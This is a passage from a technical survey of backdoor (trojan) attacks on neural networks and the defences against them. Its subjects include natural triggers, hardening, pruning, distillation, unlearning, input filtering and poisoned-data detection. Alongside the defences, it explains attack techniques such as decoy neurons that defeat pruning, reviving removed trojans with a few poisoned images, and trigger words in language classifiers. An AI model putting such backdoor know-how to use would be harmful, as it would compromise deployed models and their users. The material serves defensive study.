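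One study searched 56 normally trained models for weaknesses of the same form as 20 kinds of trojan attack from the literature. It found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of roughly 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 93.82% of the validation images to a single class. Language classifiers also had natural triggers. In one sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review could flip the output on 90% of the test reviews.

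Existing scanners, designed for planted trojans, found at most 65 of these weaknesses, so the comparison mainly shows that natural trojans need different tools. Tao and colleagues attribute the weaknesses mostly to the composition of the datasets, and less to architecture and training. For instance, if photographs of one class tend to share a colour tone, a network may learn to associate that tone with the class, and an attacker can then add it to other photographs.

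Natural trojans resemble universal perturbations, except that a natural trigger may be visible and makes the model assign images to a particular class. An attacker who can download a sign classifier can search for such a trigger, print it, and stick it on a stop sign without altering the training data. Removing planted trojans would not stop this attack, so a developer has reason to harden a model even when its entire training history is known and free of tampering.

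### MOTH: increasing the distance between classes

In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues treat small triggers as a sign that two classes lie too close together. Their measure of class distance depends on direction, so the distance from class a to class b may differ from the distance from b to a.

A patch equivalent to about 14 × 14 pixels made an ordinary ImageNet classifier label over 90% of turtle images as birds. Making it label dogs as cats required a larger patch. By this measure, turtles were closer to birds than dogs were to cats, which suggests that the classifier relied on details that have little to do with the animals.

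To find a trigger, the defender searches for a pattern δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

The search minimises L(x′, b) + λ‖m‖₁, where L is the loss for the target label b and ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, so it looks for a small trigger that makes the model predict b. In their measurements, Tao and colleagues used 100 images of class a, required the trigger to flip 90% of them to b, and kept the smallest trigger from three searches.

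MOTH repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a pair of classes whose distance seems likely to grow.
2. Find two small triggers for the pair, one from a to b and one from b to a.
3. Put each trigger on images of its source class, keep the correct labels, and update the weights.
4. Measure how much the distance has changed and use the result to choose the next pair.

The process stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. Step 1 saves much time because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes. A traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes has 903 pairs. The distance between some pairs, such as deer and horses in CIFAR-10, also can't be increased much. On one CIFAR-10 network, choosing pairs this way cut the time from 120 minutes to 30 with almost the same increase in distance.

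Training both directions together also helps. If the developer hardens only the direction from a to b, the boundary moves towards b, and a smaller trigger may then be enough to change the model's output from b to a. Hardening that direction in the next round pushes the boundary back. On the same network, class distance grew by 79% when MOTH trained the directions separately and by 109% when it trained them together.

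Across 5 datasets and 22 network designs, MOTH increased class distance by 177.63% on average and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adversarial training also increases class distance. On five small networks, it raised the average from 59 to 154, while MOTH raised it to 123. But adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy from 92.5% to 81.9%, while MOTH lowered it to 91.6%. Applying MOTH after adversarial training raised the distance to 230.

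Class distance is the shift needed to move most of a class's images across the boundary. Even when it is large, some images may lie very near the boundary, so a large class distance does not protect individual images. Tao and colleagues state that a network hardened with MOTH does not resist adversarial inputs.

### DECK: the same approach for whole-image triggers

MOTH measures a trigger mainly by how many pixels it covers, which is not useful when the trigger is a colour filter or a warp that changes nearly every pixel. DECK instead measures the change in the image's features, the intermediate values that a pretrained network, the encoder, computes from an image. Two photographs can differ at every pixel and still have similar features.

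DECK generates triggers with an encoder that turns a photograph into features, a transformation layer that alters them, and a decoder that turns the altered features back into a photograph. The defender trains the decoder once, on ordinary images, and can then use it with any classifier. For each attack, DECK adjusts the transformation until the classifier gives the target label, with penalties for changing the image's structure or features too much. The same transformation applies to every photograph of the class, but the resulting pixel changes differ between photographs.

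DECK makes its transformations more flexible in two ways. It divides the feature map into regions and transforms each one separately, because a filter may turn the centre of a picture orange and only lighten its edges. It also uses random values to fill the gaps when the decoder restores detail that the encoder discarded, because the zeros or copies of neighbouring values that common decoders use tie pixels together in fixed ways.

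Hardening then proceeds as in MOTH. The developer trains the classifier on the generated images with their correct labels, generates new images against the updated weights, then repeats both steps. The method needs only 5% of the original training data.

In tests on 9 datasets and 15 network designs, DECK increased class distance by 59.65% on average while losing less than one point of accuracy. Tao and colleagues measured the distance with DECK's own trigger generator, which probably favours DECK. They repeated the measurement on two networks with a generator based on photo filters. One network showed a similar gain, but on the other the increase fell from 53% to 20%.

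Class distance depends heavily on the triggers used to measure it. On the five small networks where MOTH had roughly doubled the distance for patches, the distance for whole-image triggers fell by an average of 0.27%. As with adversarial training, the networks learned to resist little beyond the kind of change they were trained on.

Tao and colleagues also applied DECK to 50 networks planted with six types of whole-image trojan. DECK cut the average attack success rate from 99.06% to 1.94%, while the best of seven rival methods reduced it only to 14.58%. DECK's average is this low partly because 34 of the networks had filter trojans, which it almost completely removed. On the other 16, the success rate after DECK averaged 4.90% and reached 14.22% in the worst case. The rivals did much worse on those 16, where the best of them averaged 31.03%, so DECK's lead does not depend on the filter trojans.

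This comparison comes from the DECK paper, which says the rival methods were carefully tuned. The paper also chose the attacks, all of the kind DECK was built to stop. DECK did not win every test. Against WaNet's warping trigger in a traffic-sign classifier, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.30%, while several rivals cut it to practically zero.

### Hardening an honest model makes tampering easier to find

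Scanners for trojaned models often look for unusually small triggers, so a natural trojan can make a clean model look trojaned. This was a serious problem in TrojAI, a competition run by the U.S. research agency IARPA in which entrants try to tell trojaned models from clean ones. In one round, the leading scanner wrongly flagged 32 clean models. After Tao and colleagues hardened those models with MOTH, it flagged only 6 and still caught every trojaned model it had caught before. In a separate test, hardening with DECK reduced false alarms from 14 to none.

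One proposal is for developers to publish the class distances of a hardened model. If someone later planted a trojan with a small trigger, one of those distances would drop sharply, and a customer could notice the drop.

MOTH does not work equally well for all classes. One of the six models that the scanner still flagged had classes for two traffic signs that differed only by an arrow. MOTH more than doubled the distance between these classes, from 1,842 to 3,964, but this was still less than the size of a planted trojan's trigger, 4,215. A small black mark can make one sign look very like the other, so retraining will not move the two classes far apart.

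## Hardening by removing a trojan or keeping it from being learned

A company that downloads a road-sign classifier and suspects a trojan usually has the weights and some clean photographs, but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. It can try to remove the trojan by fine-tuning the network on those photographs, but this doesn't always work. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested fine-tuning on three trojaned networks. It removed the trojan completely from a face recogniser, but the attack success rate only fell from 77% to 43.5% in a spoken-digit recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% in a road-sign detector.

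Fine-tuning on clean images often fails to remove a trojan because many trojans rely on neurons that output zero on those images and activate only when the trigger appears. Gradient descent does not change the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on every training image, so fine-tuning adjusts other parts of the network and leaves the trojan in place. A removal method needs some way to change these neurons.

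### Deleting the neurons a trojan uses

Fine-pruning deletes the idle neurons before fine-tuning. The defender needs the weights and a set of clean images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the image for features.
2. Delete these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls by a set amount.
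3. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean images.

The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean images nor the trigger, so removing them has no effect. The defender next deletes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate drops sharply. After that, the defender deletes neurons that clean images activate, and clean accuracy falls. The defender can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, so the fall in accuracy is the only signal to stop. In the three networks, the trojan stopped working after the defender deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

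Pruning alone cut the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for road signs, but Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat it. The attacker trains a network without a trojan, deletes its idle neurons, and trains the trojan into those that remain. The attacker then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, set to stay idle, so a defender who prunes the network removes them first. On the face recogniser, pruning disabled the trojan only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

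This attack makes the trojan share neurons with ordinary images, so fine-tuning can change it. Fine-pruning therefore addresses both the ordinary attack and the one prepared for pruning. Against either attack, it reduced the success rate to 0% for faces and at most 2% for speech. For road signs, the rate was still 28.8% for the ordinary attack and 36.6% for the prepared one, though the attacker's task was easier there because any wrong label counted as a success. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

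Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that this defence will keep working. An attacker could look for weights from which fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the trojan. They suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning to make this harder, but with enough noise, fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch.

Fine-pruning also works badly when the last convolutional layer is small. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) applied it to a narrow network, and the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.73% of the time. They suspect the layer had so few neurons that the same ones served both the trojan and ordinary classification.

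Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) searches every layer and relies on a different sign of a trojan, which is how easily small changes to neurons cause errors. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) slightly scaled the weights and biases of a network's neurons, choosing the changes to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Trojaned networks made more errors than a clean network under changes of the same size. In most of these errors, the network predicted the attacker's label, although no image carried the trigger. The likely reason is that larger weights and biases can push an inactive trojan neuron above zero, so that it fires on a clean image.

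ANP gives each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

min over m of [ α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

*w* and *b* are the weights and biases, L is the loss on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's value. The perturbations δ and ξ each range from −ε to ε. The term weighted by α keeps the network accurate without perturbations, and the other term keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation. Neurons that greatly increase the loss when perturbed end up with small masks.

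All masks start at 1. In each round, the algorithm perturbs the neurons with one gradient step and then adjusts the masks. After 2,000 rounds, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning. ResNet-18, the network in the main tests, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to set the masks. ANP cut the attack success rate below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, while clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average.

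It is hard to choose how strongly ANP should perturb the neurons. Against the Blended attack, a single step with ε = 0.1 left an attack success rate of 65.19%, and a single step with ε = 0.4 left 0.46%. Ten steps with ε = 0.4 left 31.34%, because the stronger search made healthy neurons look suspicious too. A company repairing a downloaded network would not know these success rates. Wu and Wang suggest tuning ANP on a known trojan, such as BadNets, and found that settings chosen this way also worked on other attacks. This is reasonable if the unknown trojan behaves like the known one, but that is hard to check.

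### Training a network to match its fine-tuned copy

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is designed to build on the partial improvement from fine-tuning, which only weakens a trojan. The defender needs the network's weights and a set of clean images, which was 5% of the training data in the main tests. The defender copies the trojaned network, fine-tunes the copy on the clean images, and freezes it as the teacher. The defender then trains the original network, the student, on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

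An attention map shows which parts of an image produce the strongest response at a given layer. A layer outputs many grids of numbers, or channels, and NAD squares them and adds them together:

A(F) = F₁² + F₂² + … + F_C²

where F_i is the grid for channel *i* and C is the number of channels. The student's training loss is

L_total = L_class + β · Σ over layers of ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

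where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, T and S stand for teacher and student, and β sets how strongly the student must match the teacher. When Li and colleagues gave a trojaned network an image with a BadNets patch, its maps concentrated on the patch. After NAD, they largely ignored it.

It isn't obvious why this works, because neither network receives a triggered image during the repair. Li and colleagues suggest that a map adds up all the channels, so training on it also affects trojan neurons that clean images don't activate. This explanation can only apply to neurons that respond at least weakly to clean images. The derivative of F² is 2F, which is zero when F is zero, so a completely inactive neuron gets no update from the map either.

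Across six attacks, NAD cut the average success rate from 99.04% to 7.22%, while fine-tuning alone left 37.36%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.66 points. The method needs enough clean data; with 1% of the training set, the average success rate was still 35.93%. If training runs too long, the student starts to reproduce whatever is left of the trojan in the teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out images levels off.

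They also chose a different β for each attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do this. Their practical rule is to raise β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

Others have had worse results with NAD. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, applied it to a traffic-sign classifier with a BadNets trojan, and clean accuracy fell from 97.69% to 15.19%. They blame the random mirror flips in NAD's training recipe, which are harmless for photographs of cats but turn a left-turn sign into a right-turn sign. The drop is probably avoidable, because Li and colleagues lost less than two points of accuracy in their own test on traffic signs.

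The trojan can also survive NAD. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), an attack named Trojan still succeeded 99.76% of the time after NAD. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that NAD compares attention maps one layer at a time and misses how maps at different layers relate. Their method makes the student match those relations too, and they report lower attack success rates than with NAD.

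### Finding a trigger and unlearning it

A defender who had the trigger could add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the model on them. The trigger would activate the trojan's neurons, so training could change them. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this with a reconstructed trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class, and the defender treats an unusually small patch as the trigger.

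This repair works well if the trigger is small and the attacker chose only a few target classes. Zeng and colleagues tested it with 5,000 clean images. It cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 98.28% to 8.76%, but the rate was still 33.96% for a faint Hello Kitty overlay and 46.88% for a smooth pattern over the whole image. They also tried a trojan that makes the network label each class as the next one in the list. No class stands out in such a network, and the success rate barely changed, from 85.02% to 82.88%.

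Neural Cleanse can also be slow because it runs a separate search for each class. It took an average of 385 seconds to reduce the success rate of simple attacks to below 20% on a dataset with 10 classes, and 1,865 seconds on one with 43 classes.

Zeng and colleagues designed I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, to avoid guessing the target class. It solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

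where x_1 to x_n are the clean images, y_i is the correct label of x_i, and C limits the size of the trigger δ. Adversarial training has almost the same formula, but I-BAU finds one δ that does the most damage across all the images, as a trigger would. The search maximises the loss on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to know which wrong label the attacker wants.

Simply alternating between finding δ and updating the weights gave erratic results over 20 runs. As in adversarial training, the ordinary update treats δ as fixed, which is safe only if the search has found the true worst case. If H is the average loss in the formula, I-BAU updates the weights with the gradient

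∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary update. The part after it is a correction that estimates how the trigger would shift if the weights changed. If δ were an exact maximum inside the limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero and the correction would vanish, so it matters only when the search doesn't find such a maximum.

I-BAU cut the success rate of simple attacks on the 10-class dataset to below 20% in about 7 seconds. Against seven triggers with seven different targets, it cut the average success rate from 98.37% to 12.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Zeng and colleagues consider a defence successful when the attack rate is near 10%, because random guessing among ten classes would give the target label that often.

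I-BAU also needs little clean data. In a test with one trojan and only 100 clean images, it cut the trojan's success rate to 4.00% and lowered accuracy by about eight points, while Neural Cleanse left the success rate at 99.92%. Zeng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove, for linear classifiers, a limit on how much worse the repaired model can do on new triggered images than on the clean set used for the repair. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of images in that set. The corresponding limit for adversarial inputs has an extra factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in an image, because each image can have its own δ. The limit is less favourable for deep networks, so the evidence that small clean sets are enough comes mainly from the experiments.

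The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In tests reported in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, I-BAU reduced the Trojan attack's success rate from 100% to 10.42%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.00% to 63.85%. On the same dataset, it cut WaNet's success rate from 97.60% to 1.30% with no loss of accuracy. I-BAU can therefore work on triggers like WaNet's warp, even though its formula assumes that the trigger is an added pattern.

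### Removed trojans can return

All these results are attack success rates measured right after the repair. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a low rate means the trojan is gone. They repaired trojaned networks with several methods, then briefly trained them further on data that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label.

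In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the extra training lasted five epochs (passes through the data) and used 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger, depending on the attack. The number had to be small enough not to teach the trojan to a network that had never contained it. Ten BadNets images would have done so, so Min and colleagues used five. If a repaired network learns the trojan from five images and a network that never had it doesn't, some trace of the trojan must have survived the repair.

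The table gives attack success rates averaged over four attacks: BadNets, Blended, a clean-label attack, and one that uses a different invisible trigger for each image.

| Network | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Never trojaned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM (a modified form of fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
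| Repaired with FST (fine-tuning that shifts the learned features) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF (trigger reconstruction and retraining) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Repaired with PAM (Min and colleagues' method) | 2.2% | 4.6% |

A low attack success rate measured after a repair is therefore valid only until someone trains the network again. This is a practical risk because companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, and an attacker may be able to slip a few images into that data. Reactivating the trojan would then take far fewer poisoned examples than planting it did. Min and colleagues did not test fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse. But BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers as Neural Cleanse does, so its failure is a reason to doubt Neural Cleanse as well.

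They also revived trojans without changing the repaired weights. They trained a small network to compute a perturbation for each image, at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, that made the repaired network respond as if it had gone through the extra training. Adding these perturbations to images with the trigger raised the attack success rate by about 66 percentage points on average. The perturbations had little effect on images without the trigger, or on networks that had never had a trojan, so they were not ordinary adversarial inputs. To compute them, the attacker needs the repaired weights or a good substitute. When the attacker prepared them for one repair method and the defender had used another, the average success rate was 32.1%.

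The repair with the true trigger shows that a trojan can be removed much more thoroughly. In that test the defender knew the trigger, put it on clean images and trained on them with correct labels. To see why this lasted, Min and colleagues blended the trojaned weights W₀ with the repaired weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

Blending the weights of the repaired and trojaned networks gives the repaired network at t = 1 and the trojaned one at t = 0. For most repair methods, the attack success rate passed 20% by the time the blend was about halfway back to the trojaned network. When the repair used the true trigger, the rate stayed low until the trojaned weights made up about 80% of the blend. The usual methods seem to stop at the first weights that give a low attack success rate, and a little training can undo such a small change.

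Path-aware minimisation (PAM), their proposed remedy, pushes the weights further away. It starts with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, since the defender doesn't have the real one. At each step, PAM moves a distance ρ from the current weights W back towards the trojaned weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to W:

W_next = W − η·∇L( W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖ )

where η is the step size. The trojan is stronger at the point nearer W₀, so the gradient calls for a larger correction than it would at W.

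PAM held up well on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The average attack success rate after the extra training was 7.48%, with a worst case of 14.26%, and the repair lowered accuracy by about five points. Min and colleagues write that the average stayed below 4.5% on all three of their datasets, but their own figure for Tiny-ImageNet contradicts this. On CIFAR-10 they used different values of ρ for different attacks, whereas a defender would have to choose one without knowing the attack. Min and colleagues recommend choosing ρ by watching clean accuracy, the same kind of rule as for β in NAD.

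### Keeping a network from learning the trojan

A developer who trains the network can try to keep it from learning the trojan. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is a method for training on a dataset that may contain poisoned examples, without a separate set of clean images. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on data poisoned with nine attacks and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in every case. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. A yellow square that always appears with the label "speed limit" is easier to learn than the many ways a real speed-limit sign can look.

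Early in training, ABL exaggerates this difference by replacing the loss ℓ of each example with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

with γ set to 0.5. If an example's loss is 0.8, training lowers it as usual. If the loss is 0.3, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Ordinary examples end up hovering around 0.5, while poisoned ones tend to fall through because the network learns them so quickly. ABL then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

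By this time the network has already learned the trojan. For the rest of training, ABL lowers the loss on the remaining examples and raises it on the ones it set aside:

average ℓ over the rest − average ℓ over the set-aside examples

ABL catches only some of the poisoned examples, so many may stay in the remaining data. Unlearning can still work because most trojans tie the trigger to a single class, so a small sample of poisoned examples is enough to break the link. Li and colleagues report that setting aside 1% of the data was effective even when half the data was poisoned. Across ten attacks, they found clean accuracy close to that of networks trained on clean data, and attack success rates close to random guessing.

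ABL depends on the attacker poisoning a fairly large share of the data. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack used only 115 poisoned images. ABL would set aside 1% of their dataset, or about 6,000 images, so at least 98% of those images would be clean, and ABL would train the network to get them wrong. It would also train the network to get clean examples wrong if nobody had poisoned the dataset. An attacker can also choose a trojan that the network learns more slowly. Two of the nine attacks, which work on the network's internal features, partly did this.

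*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes another way to expose poisoned examples, a method called CT that mixes clean images with random labels into the training data. This ruins the network's ability to recognise ordinary images but leaves the link between the trigger and its label intact. A training example is therefore suspect if the network's prediction still matches its label in the dataset.

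PDB, a newer method, takes the opposite approach to ABL. During training, the developer plants a defensive trojan meant to override any that the poisoned data might introduce. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* groups PDB with ABL and CT as proactive defences, which perform better because they assume a stronger defender who controls the training.

Min and colleagues tested only repairs to finished networks. They excluded methods that act during training because these often reduce accuracy and require more computation. They therefore did not test whether a trojan that ABL has unlearned would return as easily as one that ANP has pruned. This matters because ABL also lets the network learn the trojan before removing it.

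### What each method needs

These requirements often determine the choice of defence before any scores are compared. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which presents a software package for testing trojan attacks and defences, notes that many defences need a small set of clean samples. The amounts in the table come from the tests described above and are not strict minimums. White-box access here includes permission to change the weights.

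| Method | Clean data | Poisoned training data | Control of the original training | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Yes, a held-out set | No | No | Yes |
| NAD | Yes, 5% of the training set; much weaker with 1% | No | No | Yes |
| ANP | Yes, 1% of the training set | No | No | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse, for repair | Yes; failed with 100 images | No | No | Yes |
| I-BAU | Yes, 5,000 images; also worked with 100 | No | No | Yes |
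| PAM | Yes, plus reconstructed triggers | No | No | Yes |
| ABL | No | Yes, the suspect dataset itself | Yes | Yes, as the trainer |
| PDB | Not specified in the account above | Yes, the suspect dataset itself | Yes | Yes, as the trainer |

A company that downloads a network can use the first six methods if it can find photographs it trusts, which should not come from the supplier of the suspect model. A developer who trains on photographs scraped from the web has the most options, because they can train with ABL and also repair the finished network. The clean set may be the hardest requirement for that developer to meet, since someone has to check several hundred images for a trigger that could be invisible.

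## Input preprocessing and detection, and why their scores differ in kind

A company that rents a road-sign classifier over the internet cannot harden the model, but it can alter or check each photograph before submitting it. Detection also helps people with more access. A developer can search the training data for poisoned examples, and a buyer can scan a network before deploying it.

### Removing detail from the input

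A photograph usually contains more detail than a classifier needs, and an attacker can hide an alteration in the excess. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) remove some of this detail by reducing the colour depth (rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels) and by smoothing the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. JPEG compression also discards fine detail.

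Suppose a filter, or "squeezer", rounds 256 brightness levels to 8, spaced about 36 apart. A pixel at 100 becomes 109. If an attacker shifts the pixel by up to 8 levels, to between 92 and 108, it still becomes 109, so the filter removes the change. Near a rounding boundary, the filter can enlarge the change instead. A pixel at 90 becomes 73, but if the attacker raises it to 98, it becomes 109, so a change of 8 levels grows to 36. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge a perturbation.

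According to another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reducing colour depth works well against small changes spread over many pixels, while smoothing works against large changes to a few pixels.

Squeezing changes every input, because the filter can't distinguish legitimate inputs from adversarial ones. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes legitimate inputs as unaltered, which can't be literally true. Xu and colleagues make the weaker claim that accuracy on clean images holds up. How much detail a developer can discard depends on the task. A handwritten digit is still readable in pure black and white, but heavy blurring could make two road signs that differ only by a small arrow look the same.

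Reconstruction replaces the photograph with a rebuilt version. Xu and colleagues describe a design by Meng and Chen that uses an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds a full-size image from that list. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs tends to lose whatever is unusual about an altered one, but it can also lose real detail. The decoder outputs an ordinary image, so the existing classifier doesn't need to be changed.

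Neither method changes the weights, so a trojan stays in the network and works whenever its trigger survives the filter, as patch triggers usually do. For example, if the trigger is a white square of 5 × 5 pixels on a dark part of a sign, rounding leaves it white, and a 3 × 3 median filter removes only its four corners. The same filter would erase a one-pixel trigger. Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, also point out that one method of regenerating inputs relies on a classifier trained on clean data, which a trojaned classifier is not.

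### Flagging inputs while the system is in use

Xu and colleagues did not consider squeezing reliable enough to use alone, so they turned it into a detector. It classifies each image before and after squeezing and compares the two sets of class probabilities. If an image gets 85% "speed limit" before squeezing and 90% "stop" after, the first answer probably depended on detail that squeezing removed. Across eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade it, the detector caught 98% of adversarial inputs on handwritten digits and 85% on two sets of photographs, with about 5% false positives. Xu and colleagues describe this as a way to "harden" networks, although it leaves the network unchanged.

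Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, look for the opposite sign, an answer that is too stable. Their detector works as follows:

1. Blend the incoming photograph with each of N clean photographs, usually 100.
2. Classify the blends and measure how uncertain the network is about each one.
3. Flag the photograph if the average uncertainty is below a threshold.

A clean stop sign blended with a picture of another sign usually confuses the network. If the stop sign carries a yellow square that activates a trojan, the network keeps answering "speed limit" with high confidence. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

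H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability the network gives to class *i* for blend *n*. A blend split evenly between two classes contributes 1 bit, and one split 99% to 1% contributes about 0.08. Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula actually averages the network's uncertainty about each blend. A clean photograph would therefore look suspicious if the network gave its blends different labels but was confident about each one.

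The defender has no triggered images, so must set the threshold using clean ones. Gao and colleagues set it so that they expect 1% of clean inputs to fall below it. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With this threshold, the method caught every triggered image in their main tests on small photographs and traffic signs. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images, which contradicts their statement that a 1% false-positive rate always kept misses below 1%.

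A company renting the sign classifier could use STRIP if the provider returns class probabilities. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check added a modest 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for classification.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any image. Gao and colleagues trained a trojan that responded to the trigger only on images from seven of ten classes. They concluded that STRIP would probably fail against such trojans unless the defender had triggered examples to study.

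Liu, Khreishah and colleagues report that STRIP became unstable, and sometimes failed completely, when they changed the network's architecture or training. Their detector, TrojDef, adds random noise to the photograph instead of blending it with others, as STRIP does. At a 1% false-positive rate, TrojDef missed fewer than 0.5% of triggered inputs in nearly all their experiments. They were promoting a rival method, but their criticism of STRIP is plausible because Gao and colleagues mostly tested it on small networks that they had trained themselves.

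### Adversarial-input detectors on trojans

Researchers had built many detectors for adversarial inputs before they turned to triggers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tested whether four of these also catch triggered inputs:

- Model mutation adds random noise to the weights and counts how often the label changes.
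- The activation-space method predicts a label from each layer's values and looks for unusual changes of label between layers.
- Kernel density estimation measures how close an image's features are to those of normal images with the same label.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality makes a similar comparison, using distances to the nearest neighbours in several layers.

The table gives each detector's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first figure in each cell is for adversarial inputs and the second is for triggered inputs.

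| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square trigger | Faces, watermark trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.849 / 0.808 |
| Activation space | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.945 / 0.957 |
| Kernel density | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.780 / 0.709 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.829 / 0.877 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

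Jin and colleagues conclude that these methods detect trojans more accurately than adversarial inputs. That is true in 10 of the 16 comparisons, with one tie. Three of the four detectors did worse on trojans when the trigger was a watermark spread across the face.

Model mutation detects adversarial inputs by adding slight noise to a network's weights and checking whether the label changes. An adversarial input's label often changes because the input usually lies just across a class boundary. A triggered input lies much further from the boundary, so Jin and colleagues had to reverse the test for trojans. They added enough noise to change the labels of most clean images, then flagged the inputs whose labels stayed the same. Feature squeezing failed on triggers for a similar reason, because squeezing a triggered image barely changed the network's output.

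These detectors need access to the network's weights or internal values, so a company renting a classifier could not run them. Model mutation is also slow, taking 230 to 437 milliseconds per image when classification took less than 8. The study used one adversarial attack and a few fixed triggers, so we can't tell from it how the detectors would handle a trigger like WaNet's warp.

### Finding poisoned training examples

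A developer who has the training set can look for the examples that plant a trojan. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and then take each class in turn:

1. Record the features R(xᵢ) of each image, which are the values in one of the network's later layers, and subtract the class average R̄.
2. Find the direction *v* along which these differences vary most.
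3. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times the largest number the attacker is likely to have poisoned.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images. The method works because a trigger predicts the label so well that training amplifies its signal, which separates the features of poisoned images from those of clean ones.

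Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples almost completely if the two groups' average features are at least σ·√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ bounds the spread of features within each group. The required gap is 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ at 1%. The method can also work with a smaller gap, but rare poison is harder to find and can still be effective. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of computer code succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

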